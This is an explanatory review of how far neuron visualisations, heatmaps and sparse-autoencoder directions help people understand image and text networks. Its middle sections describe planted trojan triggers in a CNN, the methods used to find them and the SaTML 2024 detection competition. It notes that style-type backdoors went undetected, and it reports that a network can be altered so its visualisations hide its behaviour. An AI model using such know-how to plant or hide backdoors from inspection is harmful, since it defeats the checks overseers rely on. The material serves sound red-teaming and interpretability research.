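The paper calls the last four networks foundation models. They are about the same size as ViT-B, and all four scored lower in both tasks. The differences in plausibility are significant but small, with only 0.021 between the best and worst networks. In the click task, ViT-S did hardly any better than CLIP or DINOv3.

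Colin, Oliver and Serre (2026), in *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?*, also report that people predict the locations of directions better for networks trained on labels. But they belong to the same group and describe the same kind of task, so their result adds little independent support. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* was still under review in 2026.

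The test may also suit ViT-S and ViT-B better than the other networks. All the photographs came from ImageNet, and the researchers chose the directions that matter most for assigning ImageNet labels. If ViT-S and ViT-B learned from those labels, as such networks usually do, their most important directions probably correspond closely to the labelled objects. The other networks learned other tasks, and the directions that matter most for those tasks might have been easier or harder to understand.

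### Feeling sure and being right

The DINOv2 results show why researchers shouldn't rely on people's confidence that they understand a unit. Participants were more confident about DINOv2's directions than about any other network's, but it came last in click score and agreement, and second to last in plausibility. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* notes that other researchers have treated DINOv2 as a reference for interpretable representations, so mistaking confidence for understanding could have practical consequences.

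But DINOv2's average confidence rating was only 0.07 points higher than ViT-B's, and all six averages lie within 0.3 points of one another on a five-point scale. It is safer to conclude that people feel about equally confident with every network, including those on which they do much worse, than that DINOv2 makes them especially overconfident. Participants rated their confidence only when they wrote descriptions, so comparing these ratings with click scores compares confidence on one task with performance on another.

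The paper illustrates the mismatch with individual directions, including some that a participant described confidently but inaccurately and others that a participant described accurately but with little confidence. These are chosen examples, so they can't show how common such cases are.

In the 2023 study, confidence was a poor guide to accuracy with synthetic images but a useful one with photographs, and the new participants saw both. The two studies are compatible, because people can be more confident about the directions they understand within each network and still feel equally confident about an easy network and a hard one. Zimmermann and colleagues also found that photographs made people more confident than synthetic images did in every network tested with both.

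### How much depends on the heatmap

The click task counts an answer as right if it agrees with a heatmap, but a heatmap only estimates where a direction responds. The researchers therefore scored the same clicks again with heatmaps from another method, HSIC. To check how well the two methods agree, they first treated the hottest point of each HSIC heatmap as a participant's click. These points scored between 0.89 and 0.95 against the original RISE heatmaps, depending on the network. People's score of 0.86 for ViT-B is not far below this range.

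Scoring people's clicks with HSIC lowered the results for every network:

| Network | RISE | HSIC |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 0.860 | 0.738 |
| ViT-S | 0.803 | 0.692 |
| CLIP | 0.797 | 0.722 |
| DINOv3 | 0.796 | 0.724 |
| SigLIP | 0.714 | 0.578 |
| DINOv2 | 0.710 | 0.649 |

The paper says the broad order stays the same. ViT-B stays at the top, with DINOv2 and SigLIP at the bottom, but ViT-S falls from second to fourth and ViT-B's lead over DINOv3 shrinks from 6.4 points to 1.4. The finding that people do badly on DINOv2 and SigLIP therefore looks reliable, but the finding that they do better on ViT-B than on every foundation model depends more on the choice of heatmap.

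The directions are also somewhat unstable. When the researchers trained a second sparse autoencoder from a different random start, only about half of CLIP's and DINOv3's directions had a close counterpart in it, compared with 84% of DINOv2's. Leaving out the directions without a counterpart changed the click scores by at most 0.033, and ViT-S and ViT-B both still scored higher than the other four networks.

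### What goes with higher scores

The researchers also looked for properties of networks that go with higher scores. The strongest was locality, which is how far a direction's response is concentrated in a small area. For a heatmap x with n pixels, they measured it as

H = (√n − ‖x‖₁ / ‖x‖₂) / (√n − 1)

Here ‖x‖₁ is the sum of the pixel values and ‖x‖₂ is the square root of the sum of their squares. With four pixels, the heatmap 1, 0, 0, 0 gives (2 − 1) / (2 − 1) = 1, the highest possible locality. The heatmap 1, 1, 1, 1 gives (2 − 4/2) / (2 − 1) = 0, the lowest. Across the six networks, locality had a correlation of 0.91 with the click score, 0.99 with plausibility and 0.82 with agreement.

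This makes sense, because a small hot spot gives people something definite to look at. Using full photographs instead of squares left the scores almost unchanged, with ViT-S and ViT-B still on top. This suggests that local responses don't score higher on plausibility just because a small square captures them better than spread-out ones. But a property that distinguishes networks may not distinguish the units within a network. Zimmermann and colleagues had tested a similar idea on individual units and found correlations of only −0.24 to 0.14 between the contrast in a unit's activations and how well people understood it.

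Networks also scored higher if they grouped things in the broad way that people do, for example by treating a buffalo as more similar to a spider than to grass. The correlation was about 0.85 for all three scores on one set of human judgements, but 0.6 to 0.7 and not statistically significant on another. Networks that agreed with people about finer differences, such as those between two species of butterfly, did not tend to score higher.

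Six networks are very few for such an analysis. The main text reports 27 correlations, between three scores and nine properties, and six are significant. About one would be significant by chance if nothing were related. Networks that differ in locality also differ in many other ways, as the paper acknowledges. The paper describes the correlations as rank correlations, but with six networks and no ties, a rank correlation can't be 0.91, and the nearest possible values are 0.886 and 0.943. The reported correlations are presumably ordinary ones, which a single unusual network can change a lot when there are only six.

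The small number of networks also undermines the claim in the paper's title. The researchers found no significant correlation between how well people understand a network and how well it performs, and concluded that the two are largely independent. But the correlations with accuracy on ImageNet and with a test of dividing images into labelled regions were all negative, ranging from −0.48 to −0.77. With so few networks, a real, sizeable trade-off could easily fail to reach significance.

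### Clicking without an explanation

According to the paper, people must rely on real understanding in the new tasks because there is no wrong option to exploit. But they could instead consider only the main object in the photograph, a strategy that often worked in the occlusion task. It should work even better in the click task, because each trial used a direction that was important for classifying the photograph, and such directions probably often respond to the main object. The instructions warned participants that the answer wasn't necessarily about the main object, but those who considered only that object could still do well.

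The paper reports no group that clicked without seeing an explanation, so we don't know how much of a score of 0.8 comes from the explanation. That amount could also differ between networks. If the important directions of ViT-B respond to the labelled object more often than those of DINOv2, people who just click on the main object will score higher on ViT-B. The researchers criticised the matching task because its baseline varies between networks, and their own task may have the same problem.

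The study can't show what synthetic images contribute either, because every participant saw them with the photographs and the heatmaps. The heatmaps alone could be enough for many trials, since someone who sees nine highlighted dog heads will click on the head of the next dog. The instructions described the synthetic image as one of three hints and warned that it might look bizarre or unnatural, so some participants may have ignored it.

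## Do visualisations help people find faults in a network?

Synthetic images can help people find some kinds of fault, but pictures of single units are not the most helpful. In the main experiment, researchers planted twelve faults in an image network and asked people to pick the cause of each from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. People who saw images from nine methods together were right 49% of the time. Those who saw only pictures of units were right between 12% and 37% of the time, depending on the method and the units. Nobody has run a comparable experiment on faults that arose naturally.

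### Why plant a fault?

An engineer who looks at synthetic images for the label "cicada" may suspect that the network mistakes forks for cicadas, and can check this with photographs of forks. But if the engineer sees nothing suspicious, nobody can tell whether the network has no faults or has one that the images didn't show. Researchers who plant a fault themselves know it is there, so they can count how often people miss it.

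Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, built a test on this idea. Each of their faults, which they call trojans, links a trigger, such as a fork somewhere in the photograph, to a wrong label, such as "cicada". Besides the known answer, they give two reasons for using trojans: people have to work out how the network treats something new, and finding a trojan resembles what engineers need to do in practice. Finding such a fault is also the strongest of the six kinds of evidence ranked earlier.

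Ordinary test photographs may not reveal a fault of this kind. The network's accuracy on unaltered photographs was only 2.9 percentage points lower with the faults than before, and a test set without smiley stickers can't show how the network responds to them. Natural examples have the same limit, since they can only show a trigger that occurs in the dataset. Synthetic images don't have this limit, so they could be more useful than photographs for finding faults, even though they did worse in the matching task.

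### Twelve faults

The faults were of three types, with four of each:

| Type | Example | How often the trigger produced the wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | A smiley sticker turns any photograph into a "bullfrog" | 92% to 98% |
| Style | Redrawing a photograph in the style of elephant skin turns it into "ice cream" | 82% to 100% |
| Object | A fork in the photograph turns it into a "cicada" | 31% to 43% |

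Half of the patch and style faults affected only one kind of photograph. For instance, adding a green star to a photograph of a wallet made the network classify it as an orangutan, but the star was not meant to affect other kinds of photographs.

Casper and colleagues ran ten surveys, one for each of the nine methods and one for all nine together, each with a different 100 people. For each fault, participants saw ten images from their survey's method, or all 90 in the combined survey, and chose which of eight options the images resembled. The options were pictures for patches and styles, and words for objects. The researchers made the choice moderately difficult by picking wrong options that were similar to the trigger in colour or meaning. They also included a question with an obvious answer to exclude people who weren't paying attention.

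### Nine ways to look for a trigger

Four of the nine methods are neuron visualisations. Casper and colleagues used the 2017 method and a variant in which the search adjusts a small network that generates the image, instead of adjusting the pixels. They applied each to the output unit for the wrong label and to ten units in the layer just before the output.

The other five methods search for the trigger more directly:

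- TABOR looks for a trigger while penalising its size. Its developers had used it to recover triggers of a few pixels.
- An adversarial patch is a small picture that makes the network give the wrong label when someone pastes it into other photographs.
- Two methods make such patches with an image generator, which keeps them more natural. One adjusts the activations inside the generator and the other retrains the generator itself.
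- SNAFUE starts from these generated patches and looks for real images to which the network responds similarly. It searches about 265,000 image patches, tries out the 300 most similar, and keeps the ten that raise the network's confidence in the wrong label most.

An image of the "bullfrog" output unit will often show a bullfrog, because the fault has in effect made the unit polysemantic: it responds to both bullfrogs and the planted sticker. Methods that paste a patch into photographs can avoid this problem by discarding patches that resemble the target class. SNAFUE, for example, excludes images that the network already associates with the target class, although some get through. When used to find images that would make the network label hippopotamuses as Indian elephants, it returned pictures of African elephants.

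### What people found

The table gives the share of correct answers. The averages for each type are calculated from the paper's results for the individual faults.

| Images shown | Patch | Object | Style | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inner units, 2017 method | 11% | 7% | 18% | 12% |
| Output unit, 2017 method | 12% | 11% | 13% | 12% |
| Inner units, drawn by a small network | 29% | 33% | 10% | 24% |
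| Output unit, drawn by a small network | 62% | 45% | 6% | 37% |
| TABOR | 20% | 9% | 27% | 18% |
| Adversarial patches | 48% | 25% | 18% | 30% |
| Generated patches, adjusted activations | 51% | 80% | 12% | 47% |
| Generated patches, retrained generator | 42% | 71% | 13% | 42% |
| SNAFUE | 29% | 77% | 10% | 39% |
| All nine together | 58% | 81% | 8% | 49% |

The 2017 method, which the first experiments on neuron visualisations also used, did not help on average. The variant did much better with the same output units, so pictures of units can help people find faults. With the variant's images, 97 of 100 people recognised the smiley sticker, against 12 with the 2017 method. The unit and the fault were the same, so the difference comes from how the method restricts the search.

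The often-quoted 49% is the score for all the methods together. The best single method scored 47%, and the difference isn't statistically significant. Correcting for guessing among eight options lowers the 49% to (0.49 − 0.125) / (1 − 0.125) = 42%.

The average hides large differences between faults. With the combined display, people identified objects 81% of the time, but identified styles less often than they would have by guessing. For each of the eight patch and object faults, at least one method let 69% or more of its participants find the trigger. However, an engineer would not know in advance which method to trust. For example, 98 of 100 people recognised the fork from one kind of generated patch, but only one did from the other kind, although the two methods work in nearly the same way.

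Casper and colleagues sensibly recommend using several methods at once, because it is hard to predict when each will succeed or fail. But for each of the twelve faults, people did worse with the combined display than with the best single method for that fault. For example, 86% of people recognised the doughnut from the most helpful method's images, and 45% from all the images together. Presumably the less helpful images distracted people from the more helpful ones.

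### Inner units and output units

When the small network drew the images, people did better with images of the output unit (37%) than with images of inner units (24%). With the 2017 method, both scores were at chance, so those scores can't show a difference. Casper and colleagues suggest that images of inner units helped less because a network probably recognises a trigger through a pattern of activity across many units, and because a display of ten inner units will include some that have little to do with the trigger.

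The way they chose the inner units may also have contributed. They ran ordinary validation photographs through the network, doubled the activation of one unit at a time, and kept the ten units for which this raised the wrong label's score most. A unit that responds only to smiley stickers has an activation of 0 on a photograph without a sticker, and doubling 0 changes nothing, so this procedure would miss it. It would favour units that help the network recognise real bullfrogs. The software also sometimes failed to make an image for an inner unit and returned a plain grey square.

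The result is therefore good evidence against this way of picking inner units, but weaker evidence against looking at inner units in general. It does point to a practical problem, though, because an engineer who doesn't know the trigger can't choose units by how they respond to it.

### Is 12.5% the right baseline?

The surveys included no group that saw uninformative images. People who learn nothing from a display would get 12.5% right if they spread their answers evenly over the eight options, but Casper and colleagues doubt that they do. TABOR's images for the style faults essentially looked like random noise, yet 45% of participants chose the right answer for the jellybean style. The researchers suspect that the noise happened to look more like jellybeans than like the other seven options.

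A picture can also lead people to a wrong answer instead of leaving them unsure. In one case, only one person in 100 picked the fork from the less helpful set of generated patches, whereas about 12 would have done so by guessing. Most participants must have seen something in the images that fitted another option better.

So a score of 20% or 30% on one fault doesn't show that people recognised the trigger. Chance resemblance is much less likely to explain the scores above 90%, or a method that does well on several faults.

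### Heatmaps on the same faults

Casper and colleagues also tried 16 heatmap methods on the patch faults. This should have been easier, because the methods received photographs that already contained the trigger and only had to highlight it. The researchers measured how well each heatmap matched the patch's true location, and compared the results with those of a simple program that marks edges.

Most heatmap methods did little better than the edge program or did worse. Only occlusion, which covers parts of the photograph and records how the output changes, beat it consistently. Casper and colleagues conclude that methods which synthesise images achieve more with less information. They may be right, but the two scores aren't directly comparable because a program scored the heatmaps pixel by pixel, while people answered questions about the synthetic images. Someone might recognise a smiley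 sticker from a heatmap that matches its outline poorly.

### The 2024 competition

The researchers then invited others to beat 49%. *Announcing the CNN Interpretability Competition* (2023) announced a prize of 4,000 dollars for the best new method. Entrants submitted ten images or captions for each of the twelve faults, and the organisers tested them on 100 people as before. In a second challenge, entrants could use any method to identify the triggers of four secret faults, all of the object type, with one guess per fault.

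Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition*, describe the results. Yun and colleagues set a new record in the main competition with an improved version of the method that retrains an image generator. MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes* ranks the other three entries behind it:

1. Yun and colleagues: patches from a retrained image generator.
2. Moore and colleagues: an estimated trigger, which one network describes in words and another redraws realistically.
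3. Nicolson: no images, only a list of words.
4. Tagade and Rumbelow: images of the output unit with as few restrictions on the search as possible.

Tagade and Rumbelow kept the restrictions weak so that the images would reflect the network and not the method. They found that simply maximising the output unit tended to hide the planted trigger behind the label's ordinary features, so they changed what the search maximises, but the problem was still visible in their images.

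Finding the secret faults is in one way a harder test than the surveys, because the entrants had no list of options to choose from. However, they knew which wrong label each trigger produced.

| Entry | Spoon → lawn mower | Carrot → drum | Chair → salmon | Potted plant → punching bag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yun and colleagues | Wooden spoon | Carrot | Chair | Flowerpot |
| Nicolson | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Potted plant |
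| Moore and colleagues | Spoon | *Basket* | Chair | Potted plant |
| Tagade and Rumbelow | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | *Christmas tree* |
| Nguyen, using SNAFUE | Spoon | *Barrel* | *White dog* | *Boxing gloves* |

(Wrong guesses are in italics. The organisers accepted "wooden spoon" and "flowerpot".)

Two entries named all four triggers, which could hardly happen by luck. This is the best evidence so far that such tools can lead a person to an unknown fault. But one of the two entries used words instead of pictures. The guesses also came from people who had developed or chosen the method themselves and could experiment as they liked, so they don't show how well other people would do with the same images.

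Nicolson's method, TextCAVs, works as follows. For a concept such as "fork", it computes a direction v in the activations of the faulty network, using CLIP to convert the word. It then measures how strongly a small step in that direction raises the score for a label:

sensitivity = v · ∇(score)

Here ∇(score) is the gradient of the label's score with respect to the activations. Suppose that in the faulty network the sensitivity of "cicada" is 0.9 to "insect" and 0.8 to "fork". Ranking by sensitivity puts "insect" first, which is correct but doesn't help find the fault. Nicolson therefore subtracted the sensitivities of a network without planted faults. If these are 0.9 for "insect" and 0.1 for "fork", the differences are 0 and 0.7, so the trigger, "fork", ranks first.

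Yun and colleagues also compared the faulty network with an unaffected one. This comparison probably explains much of both entries' success, because it separates the fault from what the network has rightly learned. Without it, people can mistake a sensible association for a fault. Nguyen may have done this in guessing "boxing gloves" for the punching bag, since gloves and punching bags do belong together. An engineer looking for an ordinary fault usually has no fault-free copy to compare with, and another network trained on the same photographs may well have picked up the same fault.

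### Why did the style faults stay hidden?

Across the 2023 study and the competition, several methods helped people find every patch and object fault, but none reliably revealed the style faults, even though the style triggers produced the wrong label 82% to 100% of the time. The object triggers, which people found most easily, produced the wrong label less than half the time.

Casper and colleagues leave open whether current methods can't show a style or people can't recognise one. The design of the methods may also matter, because most of the successful ones search for something to paste into part of a photograph, while a style changes the whole image. Image generators are good at drawing objects, which helps if the trigger is an object but could hide a trigger that is a texture.

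An engineer who relied on these visualisations would therefore miss faults that involve the style of an image rather than an object such as a fork. For example, a network might have learned to depend on the grain of a particular camera.

### What planted faults leave untested

Casper and colleagues warn that real faults may be much harder to find than planted ones, because planting a fault tends to create a very strong association between trigger and label. They also chose triggers that the general public would recognise easily. This favours methods that produce recognisable objects, as the competition announcement stated. A method that can draw only familiar things will show the wrong thing when a network relies on something that has no name.

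The tests also gave every method part of the answer, the label that the trigger produces. For the narrower faults, the five methods that search for the trigger directly also received the kind of photograph affected. Someone inspecting a new network with 1,000 labels would first have to find out which labels to investigate.

The results also do not measure false alarms. Every survey question about a label concerned one with a planted fault. One of the eight options was always right, and participants could not answer that nothing was wrong. A display that made people suspect a fault in every label could have scored just as well, but in practice an engineer would waste a lot of time checking labels that had no fault.

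Finally, the test covered only twelve faults in one network, and its results may depend on details of the survey, such as the choice of wrong options. Some real faults also have no trigger. For example, a network may be slightly worse at recognising everything photographed in poor light, which leaves no single object for a visualisation to show. Casper and colleagues regard their test as one source of evidence, and say that failing it doesn't clearly show that a tool has no value.

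### Visualisations as a source of ideas

People who work with visualisations can also argue that a picture doesn't have to be right most of the time to be useful. If it occasionally suggests a fault that nobody had thought of, they can test the network for it. On this view, a few confirmed discoveries matter more than a low average score in an experiment.

The best-known example comes from *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (Carter et al., 2019). An activation atlas groups similar activations from many photographs and arranges a synthetic image for each group on a map. The researchers compared the parts of the map that favour "wok" with those that favour "frying pan", and noticed images that looked like noodles. This suggested that the network used noodles to tell the two pans apart. When they pasted noodles into a photograph of a frying pan, the network labelled it a wok.

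Goh and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, found units in CLIP that respond to the same subject in photographs, drawings and written words. If a written word activates the same unit as the thing itself, writing might override what is in the picture. They attached a piece of paper with the word "iPod" to an apple, and CLIP classified the apple as an iPod.

In both cases a test on the network confirmed the prediction, so the visualisations gave the researchers more than a feeling of understanding. The faults were also real, unlike those planted in experiments. But some other clear pictures have suggested ideas that turned out to be wrong, and we can't tell from a published success how many ideas failed first.

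The main weakness of these examples is that they have no comparison group. Someone who thought about kitchens for a few minutes, or looked through the training photographs of woks, might also have thought of noodles. To show that the atlas helped, a study would have to give two groups the same network and the same amount of time, give only one group the atlas, and count the faults each group found and confirmed.

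Later work gives some idea of how easy such faults are to find. Casper and colleagues counted nine successful attacks in earlier papers, three of them from Carter and colleagues, that fooled ImageNet networks by pasting one real image into another. People had designed these attacks by hand, with some trial and error. The SNAFUE method found patches that worked for all nine without human help, and most resembled the originals.

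They then searched much more broadly. For each of the 1,000 ImageNet labels, they took the five labels the network most easily confused with it and looked for real images that would switch the network's label from one to the other. In all but one of the 5,000 pairs, at least one image worked on at least one photograph. A single success with two labels as similar as "frying pan" and "wok" is therefore not very surprising. But SNAFUE screens hundreds of candidates for each pair, so its success doesn't show that an unaided person would have guessed the right one.

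The search also turned up faults that nobody had planted. A young child in the picture made the network mistake a tandem bicycle for a tricycle, probably because children often appear in photographs of tricycles. In other cases the images had several things in common, and people couldn't tell which one mattered. One set, which made the network mistake one breed of dog for another, shared brown animals, eyes, noses, blue backgrounds and green grass. After the search finds images that cause a mistake, someone still has to work out what in them causes it.

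### Exploring a text classifier

People who inspect language models face a similar task, with passages of text instead of pictures. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) presents a tool for this called SAEfarer and demonstrates it on a network that sorts news articles into four topics: world, sports, business, and science and technology. A sparse autoencoder rewrote the 768 activations for each token as a list of 6,144 directions, of which only eight could be active at once.

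A user can't look through all 6,144 directions, so the tool ranks them by how they relate to the network's mistakes. For each direction, it collects all the articles in which the direction is active and counts how the network classified them. If a direction is active in 50 articles, and the network labelled 20 of these as business when they are about science, the direction scores 40% for that mistake. The user can sort the directions by this score, then read passages that strongly activate a direction or type in new text to see whether it also activates it.

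Five PhD students who research interpretability tried the tool in two-hour video calls. After an introduction and some practice, each had 30 minutes to explore the news classifier freely, with example questions such as which directions are associated with mistakes. They found the rankings helpful and gave the tool an average of 79 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire, a score that counts as "good".

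These results concern how pleasant and clear the tool is to use. They can't show whether the displays help people find faults, because the study had no group without the tool, no planted faults and no count of the faults that participants found. Kerrigan and colleagues call the study a pilot and set out to assess usability.

The participants' difficulties are more informative than the ratings. Some found directions with high error rates but thought, after reading the short passages, that anyone might have been confused by the articles. Without the full text, they couldn't tell whether the network was wrong or the article was mislabelled in the dataset. Others copied a passage into the test box and got different activations from those on the screen, because words outside the passage had influenced the original activations.

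The top-ranked passages could also make a direction seem narrower than it is, as photographs can in image networks. One direction was most active on mentions of nuclear weapons, but at lower activations it responded to international conflict more broadly. The tool's rankings include articles where the direction is only weakly active, so a user may read only about nuclear weapons while the error rate comes largely from other articles.

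Kerrigan and colleagues also point out that the rankings show only correlations. Articles about a new games console may activate a "Nintendo" direction and get the wrong label, even though a sentence about sales figures caused the mistake. To find out whether the direction contributes to the mistake, one would have to change its activation and see whether the label changes.

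## Can a clear picture lead people to a wrong conclusion?

Yes, it can. The sentences that most activated one neuron in a language model were questions about songs in one collection of text, statements about dated events in another, and descriptions of people taking out small objects in a third. Someone who looked at only one collection would have formed a clear idea of the neuron that the other two contradict. Synthetic images carry a different risk, because an image network processes them quite differently from photographs. Researchers can guard against most such mistakes by treating a picture as a hypothesis and testing it in other ways, but thorough testing takes months for a handful of units.

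### Do synthetic images take the same path as photographs?

A synthetic image for the label "cat" strongly activates the network's "cat" output. To explain how the network recognises photographs of cats, the image should also activate roughly the same intermediate units as those photographs do, such as units for paws or whiskers. Geirhos and colleagues tested this in an unaltered InceptionV1 in *Don't trust your eyes*. They used output units because we know what those units respond to.

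For each layer, they computed Spearman's rank correlation between the activations produced by two images. This ranks each image's activations from highest to lowest and measures how well the two rankings agree. Identical rankings give 1, unrelated rankings give about 0 and opposite rankings give −1. Ranks are useful because synthetic images activate units much more strongly than photographs do, and multiplying every activation by ten doesn't change the ranking.

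Even photographs of different things have some activations in common, so the researchers put the correlations on a scale:

similarity = (s − d) / (m − d)

Here s is the average correlation between synthetic images and photographs of the same class, m is the average between photographs of the same class, and d is the average between photographs of different classes. Suppose photographs of cats have a correlation of 0.30 with one another and 0.10 with photographs of other things. If a synthetic cat has a correlation of 0.12 with photographs of cats, its similarity is (0.12 − 0.10) / (0.30 − 0.10) = 0.1.

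The similarity was roughly 0 throughout the first two thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. In many of the layers before that rise, a photograph of a cat had no more in common with a synthetic cat than with a photograph of a pizza. Geirhos and colleagues accept that a synthetic image may differ from photographs in simple features such as textures, but the two also differed in middle layers, where they expected a good visualisation to match.

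A full comparison would have taken about 1,800 years of computing, so the study used ten random classes with ten synthetic images each. Two other measures of correlation gave the same result.

The measure may exaggerate the difference because it compares activations position by position. The largest layer has 802,816 values, one for each channel at each position. A photograph usually shows one cat, while a synthetic image may repeat eyes and fur all over the picture. The synthetic image could activate the right channels in the wrong places and so get a low similarity. Comparing each channel's average activation would show how much of the difference comes from the layout.

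A reviewer asked whether the synthetic images differed only because they were unlike anything in the training data, so Geirhos and colleagues computed new values of m and d from two other collections of photographs. ImageNet-V2 has the same classes as ImageNet but is somewhat harder for networks to classify, and NINCO contains only photographs of things outside those classes. In both collections, photographs of the same class still resembled one another inside the network much more than synthetic images resembled photographs, except in the last few layers.

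This control only partly answers the question. It shows that the network processes two unfamiliar photographs similarly, but not that it processes an unfamiliar photograph like a familiar one. Comparing ImageNet-V2 photographs with ImageNet photographs of the same class would have been a closer test. But even if unfamiliarity is the cause, the network still processes the synthetic images differently.

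Geirhos and colleagues recommend this comparison as a sanity check for new visualisation methods. Failing it is a reason to distrust a method, but passing it proves little. In their example, a unit responds to grass and its visualisation shows a realistic cow standing on grass. The image would pass, but a viewer would probably conclude that the unit responds to cows. Natural examples pass automatically because they are photographs. The images of Görgün and colleagues would probably do well too, because their method imitates the activations of real photographs, sometimes including those caused by irrelevant backgrounds.

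The experiment covered only output units and images made with the 2017 method, and no people took part. It therefore gives a reason to doubt what synthetic images show about photographs, but doesn't measure how often viewers draw the wrong conclusion. Geirhos and colleagues also showed that someone with access to a network can alter it so that its visualisations are unrelated to its normal behaviour.

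### What a maximum reveals about a function

Even a synthetic image that took the ordinary path would show only where a unit's activation peaks. A variant of an example in *Don't trust your eyes* illustrates how little this can reveal. Imagine two units that look at a single pixel, whose brightness runs from 0 (black) to 1 (white):

| Brightness | Activation of unit A | Activation of unit B |
|---|---|---|
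| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

For both units, a search for the highest activation ends at a white pixel and a search for the lowest ends at a black one, so the two displays are identical. But unit A responds strongly only to nearly white pixels, while unit B responds strongly to any pixel that isn't dark. A grey pixel with a brightness of 0.5 produces an activation of 0.1 in unit A and 0.9 in unit B. If a viewer uses the display to predict the activation for that pixel, the prediction will be wrong by at least 0.4 for one of the units.

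If the units differ even more, the grey pixel can give almost 0 in unit A and almost 1 in unit B. The viewer then can't guarantee an error much below 0.5. Anyone who knows the lowest and highest activations can already guarantee an error of at most 0.5 without seeing any pictures, by always predicting their midpoint.

Geirhos and colleagues prove that this problem is general. For any unit whose activation varies, and any rule for predicting activations from its display, there is a possible unit with the same display for which the rule's largest error is at least half the range of activations. The display can't even guarantee a correct answer to the easier question of whether an input's activation is closer to the highest or the lowest value.

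Knowing more about the unit in advance helps only in special cases:

| What the viewer knows in advance | Does the display guarantee useful predictions? |
|---|---|
| The unit belongs to a neural network | No |
| The activation never falls as pixels get brighter | No |
| The activation can't change faster than a known limit | Only if the limit is low |
| The activation is a straight-line function of one number | Yes, exact ones |

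In the example, both units have a stretch where the activation changes by 1.8 for each unit of brightness. If the viewer knew that the activation could never change by more than 1 per unit of brightness, only a straight line would fit the display, and the viewer would have to predict 0.5 for the grey pixel.

With more than one pixel, even a straight-line function can be ambiguous. Suppose two units each take the brightness of two neighbouring pixels, from 0 for black to 1 for white. The first computes 0.9 × right + 0.1 × (1 − left), and the second computes 0.1 × right + 0.9 × (1 − left). Both respond most to a black pixel on the left and a white one on the right, and least to the reverse. But when both pixels are white, the first unit gives 0.9 and the second gives 0.1.

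Whether the image shows which pixel matters more depends on how one limits the search. If each pixel can range freely from 0 to 1, the search pushes both pixels to their limits, and the image doesn't show the difference. If the search limits the overall magnitude instead, the best image gives more contrast to the pixel with the larger weight. Erhan and colleagues' point that the best input for a first-layer unit is proportional to its filter applies to this second case. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that regularisation of this sort could make a display reliable for such simple units.

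The theorem describes the worst case, so it can't show how often real units have misleading displays. Geirhos and colleagues argue that their counterexamples are simple functions that training could easily produce, but they don't establish how often it does. The theorem also applies to natural examples, because two functions can share their five or ten highest peaks and still differ near those peaks, so it can't explain why people predict better with photographs than with synthetic images.

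The theory suggests that units with simpler behaviour should be easier to understand. Geirhos and colleagues tested this on 84 units for which Zimmermann and colleagues had already measured people's scores. They ran gradient ascent from photographs that strongly activate each unit and measured how sharply the direction of the search turned. People did better on units where the first steps turned less (a correlation of −0.36). This support for the theory is only preliminary, because the relationship weakened when the analysis included all 512 steps, and another measure of straightness was not clearly related to people's scores.

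### Why people still do better than chance

In the matching task, people chose the right photograph much more often than by guessing. This looks hard to reconcile with a proof that a display can't guarantee even a rough prediction.

Part of the answer is that the theorem covers every possible input, while participants compared only extreme photographs.

The theorem implies that a picture cannot guarantee a correct conclusion, but viewers can still reach one. Suppose a viewer always assumes that inputs halfway to the picture activate a unit nearly as much as the picture itself. This viewer will be right about unit B and wrong about unit A. If a network contains mostly units like B, the viewer will score well, even though the displays don't show which kind of unit each one is. Geirhos and colleagues describe this as a trade-off in which a viewer who does better than chance on one function must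 do worse than chance on another with the same display.

The trade-off matters in practice only if the network contains the other function, and the human experiments are the best evidence on whether it does. People did well with natural references on randomly chosen units, so their assumptions about most units seem good enough for telling extreme photographs apart. But they did much worse with less extreme photographs, where activations depend on the part of the function that the peaks don't show.

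Viewers also have no known way to tell in advance which units will be misleading. Their confidence is not a reliable guide, since participants have confidently given wrong descriptions of some directions.

### Different texts, different meanings

Natural examples avoid the problem of unnatural images, but they depend on the dataset they come from. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, discovered how much this can matter when they looked for meaningful neurons in BERT, a language model. They ran 624,712 sentences from four collections through the model and ranked them by how strongly they activated individual neurons in the last layer. For neuron 221, three of the collections suggested quite different meanings:

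| Collection | What the top sentences were like |
|---|---|
| Questions from the website Quora | Someone asks what a song means |
| Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset | Something happened on a particular date |
| Online novels | Someone takes an object out of a coat, pocket or briefcase |

To see whether this was typical, the researchers looked at sets of ten sentences and noted any pattern they found, such as a shared topic or sentence structure. Each set contained either the sentences that most activated a neuron, the sentences that most activated a random direction in the layer, or random sentences. Two people judged each set, knowing which collection it came from but not which of the three kinds it was.

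| Kind of set | Number of sets | Both people found a pattern | Only one did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top sentences for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Top sentences for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% |

People rarely agreed on a pattern in random sentences, and in that sense the patterns they found in the top examples were real. However, a neuron's pattern often changed with the collection of text, and the researchers counted an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron. Random directions, which are arbitrary mixtures of neurons, usually showed a pattern too, and did so just as often as single neurons. A clear pattern in the top examples is therefore poor evidence that a neuron is dedicated to it.

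To see how this happens, we can picture sentences as houses on a map, with similar sentences close together. Each collection of sentences is a separate town, and a neuron measures how far east a house is. The ten easternmost houses in one town may all be by the harbour, while those in another are around a hospital. Each group has something obvious in common, but the neuron measures only how far east the houses are.

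The four collections occupy largely separate regions in BERT, since a simple classifier could usually identify which collection a sentence came from using its activations. The evidence that the patterns come from neighbouring sentences is weaker. Bolukbasi and colleagues compared how similar the top sentences were to one another with how similar they were to their nearest neighbours. The two sets of similarities overlapped significantly more when people had found a pattern (0.026 on a scale from 0 to 1) than when they had not (0.010), but both overlaps were small.

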